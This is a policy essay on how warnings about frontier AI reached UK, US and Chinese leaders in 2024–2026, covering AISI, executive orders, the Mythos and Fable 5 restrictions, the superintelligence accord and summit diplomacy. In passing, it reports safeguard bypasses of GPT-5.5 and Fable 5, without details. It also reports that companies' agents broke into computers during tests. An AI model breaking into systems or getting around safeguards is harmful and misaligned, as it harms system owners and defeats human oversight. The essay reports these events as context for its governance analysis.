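Critics doubt that AISI can do what Burnham needs from it, because companies choose what to show it. In April 2026 its testers took six hours to find a way around all the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. Parliament has also had trouble getting access to AISI. In September the Business and Trade Committee complained to AISI's director that a meeting request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (UK Parliament).

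The government replies that AISI is the best-funded body of its kind and works closely with companies, including Anthropic. That is a fair reply on expertise, but it doesn't address the complaint about power, since AISI had no right to check the repair of the flaw it found in GPT-5.5.

The campaign group ControlAI wants to turn AISI into an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues that Labour's pledge relied on abilities that were hypothetical in 2024 but that Mythos has since made real. Companies might share less with an institute that could punish them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path", because it keeps Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments while calls for regulation grow. A legal right to test models would make AISI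 less dependent on companies' goodwill, but a company could respond by releasing its best models in Britain later or not at all.

How much that threat matters depends on Britain's leverage. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told ITPro that Britain should consider making openness a condition of operating there. Ough thinks Britain could gain influence by backing models that anyone can download and building far more data centres, but that would take years, and the summit is in November 2027.

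*The Guardian*'s Robert Booth expects Burnham to present Britain as a power broker, as Harold Macmillan did between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev. A go-between needs two sides that want a deal, and Trump has shown little interest in a deal on AI. The Bletchley summit is a more useful precedent. Sunak's achievement there was getting the United States and China to sign the same text, but it placed no binding limits on anyone. AISI's standards may be more likely to change what companies do, because companies can adopt them without waiting for a treaty, though outsiders would still need a way to check that they had.

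## Did warnings change what American and Chinese leaders did?

British prime ministers can do little more than ask the largest AI companies to cooperate, because almost all of those companies are American or Chinese. An American president can order the American companies to hand over test results, and the Chinese government has even more power over Chinese ones. The American record is much fuller than the Chinese one, but much of it comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

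### Biden and the order of October 2023

*Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports that Joe Biden's council of science advisers gave two of its 2023 meetings mainly to AI, and that the subject also came up twice in his Cabinet that year. He also questioned technology executives and civil society groups. In June he told campaigners in San Francisco to take as long as they needed.

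Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, said that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden saw fake images of himself and his dog, and heard voice cloning, which can turn three seconds of someone's speech into an invented conversation. He worried that scammers would call older Americans in a relative's voice, and he made labelling AI content a priority. The closest Reed's account comes to loss of control is a *Mission: Impossible* film that Biden watched at Camp David, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed spoke on the record, but he was promoting an order that Biden was about to sign.

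The order of 30 October 2023 covered much more than fake voices. It required leading developers to share safety test results with the government under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct industry for national security. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write safety standards. Agencies had 90 to 365 days to complete their tasks, with the earliest deadlines for safety and security. The demonstrations probably won Biden's interest, and his staff then wrote an order that also covered dangers nobody could show him in a meeting.

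The timing is evidence against a simple version of the attention view. On the Thursday before the signing, Biden met his aides to finish the order. The war between Israel and Hamas was less than three weeks old, and the White House was also dealing with a mass shooting in Maine. The aides had planned a 30-minute meeting, but it lasted 70 minutes. But most of the work on the order, like the work on Sunak's summit, came before the war.

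Biden's order was easy to undo because Congress had not made it law. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the revocation ended a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Trump's officials later badly wanted that kind of information. They kept the government's testing body but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

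### What Trump heard in 2025

Shortly before Trump's inauguration, Sam Altman told him in a 25-minute call that the industry would achieve AGI during his presidency, according to three unnamed people cited by The Japan Times (2025). Altman added that OpenAI and its partners had agreed a $100 billion data centre deal to achieve it before Chinese competitors. The same forecast frightens many researchers and is the main premise of the warnings about advanced AI, but Altman seems to have presented it to Trump as an achievement that would come during his term, without warning him of the dangers.

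Trump heard similar things in public. At the launch of his AI plan in July 2025, the head of the chip company AMD called it "an excellent blueprint", according to Fortune (2025). The White House's *President Trump, Tech Leaders Unite to Power American AI Dominance* (2025) collects more praise, including thanks from Google's Sundar Pichai for keeping the country "at the forefront". The page is promotional, and some executives may have been franker in private, but their public remarks would have given Trump little reason to worry about the danger.

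At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He feared that too much regulation would kill a young industry, and suspected that companies asking for rules wanted to crush future competitors. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes these views as common among Trump's officials at the time. Its writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

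### Mythos divides the White House

By the spring of 2026, Vance's tone had changed. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report that rests partly on unnamed sources, describes a call he held with Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Pichai and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Vance was alarmed that models like Mythos could attack small-town banks, hospitals and water plants that local governments had no means of defending. "We all need to work together on this," he said. A White House briefing had contributed to his alarm.

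Reports differ on when the call took place. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*, citing CNBC, puts it about a week before Anthropic released the Mythos preview. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* puts it in the same week as a report that unauthorised users had accessed Mythos, which suggests a later date. If the earlier date is right, Vance acted on a private warning before the public was warned.

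Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who warned the banks on 7 April, joined a meeting on 17 April between Amodei and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Anthropic was then in court against the government. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk". An unnamed source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said everyone was complaining, "So this got elevated to Susie". The dispute may therefore have been as important as the warning in getting Amodei the meeting.

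When reporters asked Trump about the meeting that day, he said, "I have no idea," according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026). He may just have been avoiding the question. If his answer was true, the warning had reached his vice president, Treasury secretary and chief of staff, but he knew little about what they were doing with it.

Even David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering", told people to take Mythos seriously. According to CP24 (2026), he said that people should always ask whether Anthropic was using fear as a tactic, but that he would give it credit on cyber security. He later said there was no "existential threat" as long as people used the new tools to strengthen their defences. His response was close to what the discounting view recommends, since he accepted the claim with the best evidence without endorsing the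 larger one. The officials who were more alarmed than Sacks were also talking about hackers, not about machines that people could no longer control.

There was agreement about the danger but not about what to do. Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared a possible review of new models to drug approval, and the administration's allies objected that this would slow American companies. In mid-May, Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) attributed the delay in executive action to disagreement among officials and a "time crunch" caused by Trump's summit in China. This is the most direct American evidence for the attention view, although lack of time is only one of the two causes the article gives.

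The White House delayed the order again on 21 May. Bessent was privately alarmed by the slow pace, including that of a top White House cyber official, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a three-way fight between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials who favoured the industry. Announcements about CAISI's testing disappeared from NIST's website during the dispute.

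Trump signed an executive order in early June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. The order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Participation is voluntary (Williams 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order*).

### A phone call and a compulsory order

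Within two weeks the same government had forced two frontier models off the market. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the events from interviews with more than half a dozen people, most of them unnamed. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. Amazon researchers found a way around those safeguards (a jailbreak) that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and told Anthropic.

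On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a call about something else. They told him to take it to Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that he was worried about every company's frontier models. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Shortly after 5 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone. Herrera and Nolan call this the first time Washington had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

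Jassy's remark on an unrelated call led to a ban in about a day, whereas eight weeks of drafting had produced a voluntary review. He was unusually credible because Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from his report. If he had not been on that call, Bessent might have heard about the flaw much later or not at all.

The episode does not fit the attention view well. The United States and Iran reached their interim deal on 14 June, two days after the letter, so the government took its strongest step on AI in the last days of a major negotiation. But Bessent and Lutnick took the visible actions, and the published accounts contain little about Trump's part. The accounts therefore fit the narrower version of that view, which allows for delegation.

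The order is even harder to square with the idea that America won't slow down while China is racing. Cyber security experts complained that it would help China, and the government issued it anyway. But fear of China was also a motive. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency had already wanted emergency controls, and that officials suspected a South Korean telecoms firm with access to Mythos of having Chinese ties. SK Telecom, the company named in other reports, denied any such link. Evidently, rivalry can lead a government to restrict its own companies when its immediate worry is that a model will reach its rival.

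The order was not a good example of careful discounting either. Anthropic said that the flaw was narrow and that users could get the same results from other models. If so, removing two models did little for safety. A legal researcher at LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground". Unnamed sources in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) said that the government had used "a blunt instrument" instead of "a scalpel" because personalities clashed and it was struggling to keep up. By 18 June the two sides were reportedly working on a deal to restore access.

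The White House was also losing the specialists who might have handled such a case better, so even an attentive president would have had few to turn to. Sacks had moved to an advisory council, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan and the head of policy for Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, both planned to leave by the end of June (Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026)). Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent's side thought Cairncross lacked urgency.

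### What the September accord requires

After the Hugging Face attack and the disclosures that followed, Trump still dismissed the case for rules. In mid-September he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document he called "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding".

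Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists four layers of checks that the companies promise. They will monitor what their models can do during training and use, and try to stop the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team and an independent outsider will each check whether these controls work. A committee of the board will receive both sets of findings and make sure the company fixes any problems. The promise about breaking into systems directly addresses the summer's incidents, so that specific warning influenced the text even though Trump had called the larger fear a hoax.

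Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable, and that Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting without signing. The government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe a testing method. A company that hired a lenient auditor or left the accord would break only its promise. The Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that deceive consumers, so it might act against a signatory that falsely claimed to have an auditor, but that would be an indirect way to enforce AI safety.

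The text acknowledges that some of its measures might later become law. CNA reported that the signatories also agreed on 3 December to announce by the end of the year how they would put their internal controls in place, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make it easier to see whether the companies keep their promises, but they add no penalty for breaking them.

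The administration gives several reasons for stopping there. Vance said at the signing that he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police" (ABP Live, *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*). He also argues that a slowdown could help Chinese firms, and that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse the technology. The law enforcement argument is reasonable for fraud or hacking by criminals, but not for the incidents that led to the accord, in which the companies' own agents broke into computers during tests.

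In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the accord's terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That fairly describes how little the accord requires, though outside auditors would be an improvement if they had real access.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the testing centre

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and has no background in technology. He put American leadership first because "the risk of not being first is high". He told *The Wall Street Journal* that being first would help the United States deal with the dangers, including those from its adversaries (Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White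 House AI task* (2026)). This is the strongest version of the rivalry view, in which being ahead is itself a form of safety.

Vance and Bessent belong to the force, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026), and its leaders include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. It reports to Trump and Wiles, so warnings can reach the president much more directly than they could in April. It will also consult AI companies, public interest groups and religious organisations (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026)). Sacks and Nvidia's Jensen Huang still advise Trump separately, so the force competes with them for influence over him.

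The force's charter directs it to review AI risks and how companies now report breaches, and to recommend improvements "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites the *Journal*. The force could still propose a law, but the wording suggests making better use of powers the government already has. Biden's order had at least required companies to report their test results.

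The clearest institutional change since October is a second task force at the Justice Department, which created it in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. It coordinates investigations and prosecutions that involve AI, and works with Clayton's force. It targets foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that break the law, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Its lawyers are also to advise on proposals that help innovation "without burdensome regulation". The government now has another body to deal with the misuse of AI, but still has none that is clearly responsible for loss of control.

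CAISI's funding has not kept pace with these announcements, and at the end of November it was still about an eighth of AISI's. Anthropic had raised $65 billion in a single funding round, 6,500 times CAISI's annual budget. Most frontier developers are American, so the US government ought to find testing them easier and more useful than the British government does.

One small sign suggests that officials weighed a particular claim. In December the White House repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret, posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders can't tell whether the assessment was sound without seeing the reasoning. Still, a specific judgement like this is much better evidence that officials had reasons for discounting a warning than calling the whole subject a hoax is.

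### How warnings reach Xi Jinping

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Chinese Communist Party, held a study session on AI. Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. According to the official summary, Xi said AI brought unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. He called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of dangers and respond to emergencies, so that AI stays safe, reliable and controllable.

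The summary of the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI is evidence that Xi had received some warning and wanted party officials to know it, but it is weak evidence that recent warnings had changed his mind. He had used the same phrase about AI being safe, reliable and controllable at a Politburo session in October 2018, years before ChatGPT. Most of the 2025 summary was about China's need to make its own chips and software. Trump raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145% the same month, so the trade dispute did not push AI off the Politburo's agenda, and it probably made self-reliance more urgent.

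Xi's later statements are similar. His call in September 2026 to keep AI "under human control" repeats a principle from his government's 2023 proposal for global AI governance. He may repeat it because he has long believed it, or because officials find it a useful formula for summits.

Inside the Chinese Communist Party, warnings travel largely through internal reports that the public never sees. Ministries, state journalists, universities and think tanks write them for senior officials, and a leader may write an instruction in the margin that sets several ministries to work. A warning can move quickly if a senior leader wants to hear it. But officials further down have reason to soften a report that contradicts a policy the leader has endorsed, and a scientist whose report is ignored can't easily take the argument to parliament or the press.

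Some scientists who take extreme risks seriously have standing with China's leaders. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, has joined Western scientists in signing statements that warn of catastrophic harm from AI, and Xi wrote to him in 2024 to praise his work. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, chairs an expert committee that advises the government on AI governance. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and state-backed laboratories that began work in February 2025, serves as a counterpart to AISI but has no power to demand a company's models.

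Xi's letter shows that he respects Yao, but not that they have discussed loss of control. The summary of the Politburo session leaves out most of what Zheng said and any questions the members asked him. Outside researchers can see that experts have access to the leadership, but they usually can't see which warnings were passed up, who changed them on the way, or what Xi wrote on them.

### China's rules at home

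China regulated AI services before the United States did, and with binding rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow rules on content, and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated material. The main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, answers to a party commission that Xi chairs, so concerns about what chatbots tell people can reach him quickly.

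Beijing's 2023 rules are mostly about political and social control. They require content to reflect "core socialist values". They do not apply to models that a company develops or uses internally without offering them to the Chinese public, so they would not by themselves cover the dangers of internal use that AISI described to Burnham.

The possibility that people could lose control of AI appears in a voluntary safety framework that Chinese standards bodies published in 2024 and updated in 2025. China's cabinet planned a general AI law in 2023 and 2024, then left the draft off its plan for 2025. As in Washington, the binding measures deal with familiar harms and leave loss of control to voluntary guidance.

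### Trump and Xi at each stage

| Stage | Trump | Xi |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving | Warnings about Mythos reached his senior officials; it is unclear how much they passed on in April 2026 | Lectures to the Politburo and internal reports that outsiders can't read |
| Believing | Calls AI takeover a hoax but says "we have to be careful" | Speaks of unprecedented risks; his private view is unknown |
| Giving priority | A summit and infighting helped to delay the June order | AI reached the Politburo during a tariff dispute, mainly as a question of self-reliance |
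| Deciding | Voluntary review and accord; compulsory limits on two Anthropic models | Binding rules for public services; voluntary guidance on loss of control |
| Following through | Auditors due by 31 December 2026; the force's report due in February 2027 | Companies register and label AI services; outsiders can see little oversight of frontier models |

The table probably makes Trump's government look more disorganised than Xi's. American officials complain to reporters, and journalists could reconstruct the June decision almost hour by hour. Similar quarrels between Chinese ministries might never become public. Trump's casual remarks also reveal more of what he thinks than Xi's prepared speeches do, so the difference between the two leaders' beliefs is less certain than it looks.

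Scarce attention explains part of the American delay in May 2026, and the departure of specialists made the shortage worse. It does less to explain Biden's long meeting in October 2023 or the order against Anthropic. A single Politburo session is almost no evidence of how Xi spends the rest of his time.

Rivalry explains most of what both leaders say about AI, and probably why Trump wants no binding limits on training. It doesn't explain why his officials pulled two American models, or why Beijing burdened its own companies without waiting for Washington to do the same. The Chinese rules seem to come more from the party's wish to control information, which none of the three explanations covers. Such rules may slow a product's launch, but they also protect the party, so Xi could approve them without believing any warning about superintelligence.

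The explanation that leaders had considered reasons for discounting the warnings fits some of Trump's advisers better than it fits his own remarks. Sacks distinguished the cyber threat from the existential one, and the June order asked for early access to models at little cost. CAISI's small budget still counts against this explanation.

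## Did wars and trade disputes push AI off summit agendas in 2026?

Trump, Xi and other leaders met often in 2026, and a war or a tariff dispute was on the agenda of nearly every meeting. If such crises crowd out warnings about AI, the effect should be visible at summits, because time is limited and governments publish much of what they agree on. The published text is better evidence of priorities than a speech because every participating government has to accept it.

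### The G7 lunch at Evian

Leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies joined by the European Union, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, just after the interim deal with Iran. Before the summit, Goheen expected it to focus on AI and quantum technology but warned in *G7 France* that the oil crisis might overshadow both. The wars in Iran and Ukraine dominated the talks, and the leaders left AI until the last day, as Chan (2026) reports in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*.

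The leaders then discussed AI over a working lunch. Trump came with Bessent, Lutnick and Rubio, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and Google DeepMind CEOs push for US-led global AI coalition*. Manthorpe (2026), in *AI's most powerful bosses deliver message to world leaders*, describes what Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis told the leaders behind closed doors. All three said governments had very little time. Hassabis spoke of three to five years. Amodei thought AI would be better than people at everything in one to two years, and Altman expected "systems with astonishing power" in another year or two. They warned about cyberattacks, bioterrorism, nuclear weapons and war, and barely mentioned jobs.

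Amodei, Hassabis and Altman disagreed about the remedy, so a leader who believed every warning at that lunch would still have had to choose between three proposals. Amodei wanted a US-led coalition of democracies to control access to the technology and "isolate common adversaries" such as China. Hassabis proposed a US-led technical standards body that could revise its standards every quarter. Altman asked for an international forum with common testing standards, according to Ya Libnan's *New global order* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. He wanted broad access once guardrails were in place, and feared that AI's real risks could become an excuse for concentrating power.

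None of the leaders seems to have responded to warnings about advanced AI in any detail. Keir Starmer, in his last days as prime minister, said that "if AI leaders are worried about this, politicians are worried," and then talked about keeping the public's consent. Canada's Mark Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead a coalition.

Five days earlier, the American order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had cut off the citizens of every non-American leader in the room from the models, but Manthorpe's sources said that nobody mentioned it directly. The leaders were blunter elsewhere. On his way to the summit, Carney said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". Emmanuel Macron, the host, called the American decision "a bad thing" in some respects, according to Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks*. These leaders worried at least as much about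 depending on Washington as about losing control of AI.

The G7's Evian summit produced little text on AI. In *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*, Kirton (2026) counts nine documents, 9,161 words and 172 commitments. Ten of the commitments concern children's safety online, which Macron had put on the agenda months before, and Kirton finds no others on AI. The leaders discussed frontier AI in three sentences of their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss its risks and opportunities, asked a group of cyber experts to share information, and encouraged cyber security agencies to talk to each other. Those sentences contain 106 words, just over 1% of the summit's total, and do not mention loss of control.

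In his closing press conference, Macron promised that democracies would build a platform for common standards on frontier models, and that ministers would meet in September to finalise the work. He wanted to keep the models away from authoritarian regimes and people who might threaten cyber security. Leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models (techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026)). Both plans were mainly about who should have powerful AI rather than whether anyone can control it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reports that the lunch produced nothing binding. The White House had lifted its ban on the two Anthropic models by the end of June.

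### Did the Iran war shorten the G7's text on AI?

A year earlier, at Kananaskis in Canada, the G7 had made 70 commitments on AI and quantum technology. Digital commitments made up 47% of that summit's total, according to Bitter (2026) in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*. He attributes the fall in that share at Evian largely to the high number of other commitments there and to the prominence of wars and economic problems.

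The first of those causes can't explain much. If the G7 had again made 70 digital commitments, they would have been about 41% of the 172 commitments made at Evian, but Kirton counted only ten, or about 6%.

The war is also a weaker explanation than it looks. Israel attacked Iran two days before the Kananaskis summit opened, and leaders still agreed to the 70 commitments, though officials had probably drafted most of them before the attack. The commitments were largely about growth and competitiveness, so they are poor evidence that leaders took warnings about AI more seriously in 2025. By the time of the Evian summit, the United States and Iran had a deal. Kirton thinks the deal gave leaders space to do more on Ukraine and the Indo-Pacific, and Italy's Giorgia Meloni said it had improved the mood.

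Ebola is a better test of whether the agenda was full. It was not on the original agenda, and the World Health Organization declared the outbreak an international concern only on 17 May. A month later the G7 issued an 824-word statement with 11 commitments, and Macron put the emergency aid at more than €1 billion. The leaders also issued their first text on cancer. So a busy summit could respond quickly to a new danger, at least when no government stood to lose from the response.

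The leaders made fewer commitments on subjects that divided them. They made none on climate change, which Trump strongly disliked discussing, or on the tariffs he had raised 12 days before the summit. Kirton suggests they may have made none on tariffs because they believed Trump would not agree to any. Kirton also attributes the gap on AI partly to America's technical lead, since Washington was still working out its own position on common rules.

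American displeasure does not always prevent a statement, however. The European campaign to protect children online had irked the United States, according to Al-Monitor (2026), but the leaders still adopted a statement on it, which Macron's officials had spent months preparing. Nobody seems to have brought a comparable draft on frontier AI, and one lunch was too short to write one. A defender of the attention view could therefore say that officials had not done the preparatory work on AI, even though it was on the agenda.

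### The Security Council session of 23 September

France convened a UN Security Council session devoted to AI, so wars and trade disputes could not take time from the subject there. In the same week, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards on AI were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

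*Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports testimony that was starker than the companies' usual public language. Amodei said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing.

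Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, said the company heads were right and that governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. He also repeated Burnham's promise to pursue global standards through the G20. His French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and said the international community must now regulate AI.

The United States opposed new international limits on AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". The United States is a permanent member of the UN Security Council and can veto any binding resolution there. Borenstein and Peltz report no decision from the Council's session.

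This is the clearest case from 2026 in which governments made time to discuss AI and still reached no agreement. It shows more about governments than about their leaders, since foreign ministers spoke for Britain and France and an adviser spoke for the United States. But Trump had given the same answer to the General Assembly the day before, so more of his time would hardly have changed the American position. His refusal fits the rivalry view, because he said the United States was trying to win a race with China. Kratsios may also have found the warnings unconvincing.

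The war in Ukraine gave Volodymyr Zelensky a reason to raise AI. He told the General Assembly that AI might soon begin to decide what happens on the battlefield, and that his country needed peace before then. A Russian drone that seemed to be using AI had killed three Ukrainians the month before.

### Trump and Xi in Beijing and Washington

The benchmark for any AI agreement between Trump and Xi is the one Joe Biden reached with Xi in Lima in November 2024. The two leaders affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the promise, which was short, covered one kind of weapon and included no way to verify compliance.

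Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists the combined results of the two meetings. The presidents set up bodies for trade and investment, planned tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027 and agreed to communicate better about AI risks. Most of these results concerned trade, but trade was also much of the reason they met, and they might have had fewer chances to discuss AI if calmer relations had made the meetings unnecessary.

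The Washington summit produced a channel for handling AI incidents, which both governments announced along with faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). Bessent had earlier described a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. It would work only if the government at fault knew about the incident in time, and in the summer of 2026 companies often took weeks to disclose incidents.

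The two sides described the talks differently. The White House said both presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". China's account of the next summit still used "artificial intelligence". Neither announcement settled whether the two governments agree on what counts as an incident, which matters more than the wording.

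### Shenzhen and the chip controls of 16 November

The US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips three days before the US and Chinese presidents met again, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been able to rent computing power from data centres in other countries. The new rules restricted that remote access. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the dispute.

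Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had done for no other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. He could instead have answered the controls by limiting exports of the minerals that American manufacturers need. China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States would expire later that month. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thought Beijing attributed the controls to divisions inside the administration and wanted to protect its relationship with the president. Bessent and Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the rules, sat beside Trump during the talks.

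The controls made access to chips the most urgent AI question, but they did not push AI off the agenda, because the trade dispute was itself about AI.

The meeting lasted about an hour, then continued over an unplanned lunch. In his opening remarks, Trump talked about the Strait of Hormuz, Iran's nuclear programme, the trade balance and sales for American farmers. According to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, Xi raised trade, drugs, illegal migration, online fraud, AI and Taiwan. If the presidents covered all of this in the hour, they had only a few minutes for each subject, including interpretation.

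The Chinese and American accounts of what was said about AI at Shenzhen overlap only partly. In the Chinese account, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and repeated his usual line about human control, but military decisions are not mentioned. The source for the promise to keep people involved in those decisions is Bessent's CNBC interview the next day. Washington had not published its own account when the first reports appeared.

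Bessent's wording also shifted from "any military decisions" to "major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The narrower version would let an AI system choose a small target or shoot down a drone on its own, but it would still go well beyond the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. The 2026 agreement is less certain, however, because both governments put the 2024 promise in writing.

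Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, but in the same interview he said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese general who heard both statements might doubt that the United States would keep people in charge if doing so slowed it down in a war.

### Crowded agendas or conflicting interests?

| Meeting | Competing subjects | Place of AI | Result on AI |
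|---|---|---|---|
| Trump and Xi, Beijing, May | Mainly trade | Unclear | Possibly the promise of better communication about AI risks |
| G7, Evian, June | Iran, Ukraine, Ebola, minerals | One lunch and 106 words on frontier models | Ministers and experts to hold more talks |
| Security Council, September | None in the session | Whole session | No reported decision |
| Trump and Xi, Washington, September | Trade, military communications | One of several subjects | Incident channel |
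| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, November | Iran, trade, Taiwan, drugs | One of several subjects in about an hour | Pledge to cooperate; Bessent's account of a military promise |

AI seems to have gained time at summits as wars and trade disputes continued, which suggests that these crises did not simply push it aside. Bitter writes that heads of AI companies joined G7 leaders in a working session for the first time, and the Security Council heard from several of them three months later. This attention did not lead to binding commitments.

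Conflicting interests explain that gap better than a shortage of time. The United States and China could agree on a channel for incidents, and apparently on human involvement in military decisions, while arguing about chips and tariffs. Both want to avoid a war started by accident, and neither promise requires them to slow AI development. Common rules for frontier models would affect American companies most, and the United States rejected them in a session with nothing else on the agenda.

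Still, leaders can make the simple promises in a few minutes, whereas testing standards need months of technical work. A government whose best officials are busy with Hormuz may never do that work. The crises could therefore have limited leaders to easy agreements without removing AI from the agenda. The work between summits would help show whether disagreement or distraction was the cause. If officials had months to work on Macron's platform and still could not agree on standards, crowded summits would be a poor explanation. The case for distraction would be much stronger if officials never met because their governments had moved them to other work.

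### The G20 in Miami

The G20 brings together the largest rich and developing economies, including China. Trump is to host its summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. In July Kirton said the plan was for few agenda items and few meetings of ministers beforehand. The group's finance ministers had met only once, alongside another meeting. With so little preparation, the leaders are unlikely to reach a detailed agreement on AI, even if they want to discuss it.

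By late November, much of the public discussion was about a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi. The tariff cuts planned at their earlier summits still had no start date, and the trade truce was weeks from expiring. Both men also had reason to reach an agreement before a new Congress took office in January, because Democrats were signalling they would press for stricter chip controls.

The Miami summit has a short agenda, so if the leaders ignored AI there, the American host's position would be a more likely reason than a lack of time. Britain will host the G20 in 2027 and wants agreement on the Manchester Compact, but the G20 works by consensus, so an American refusal could still block it.

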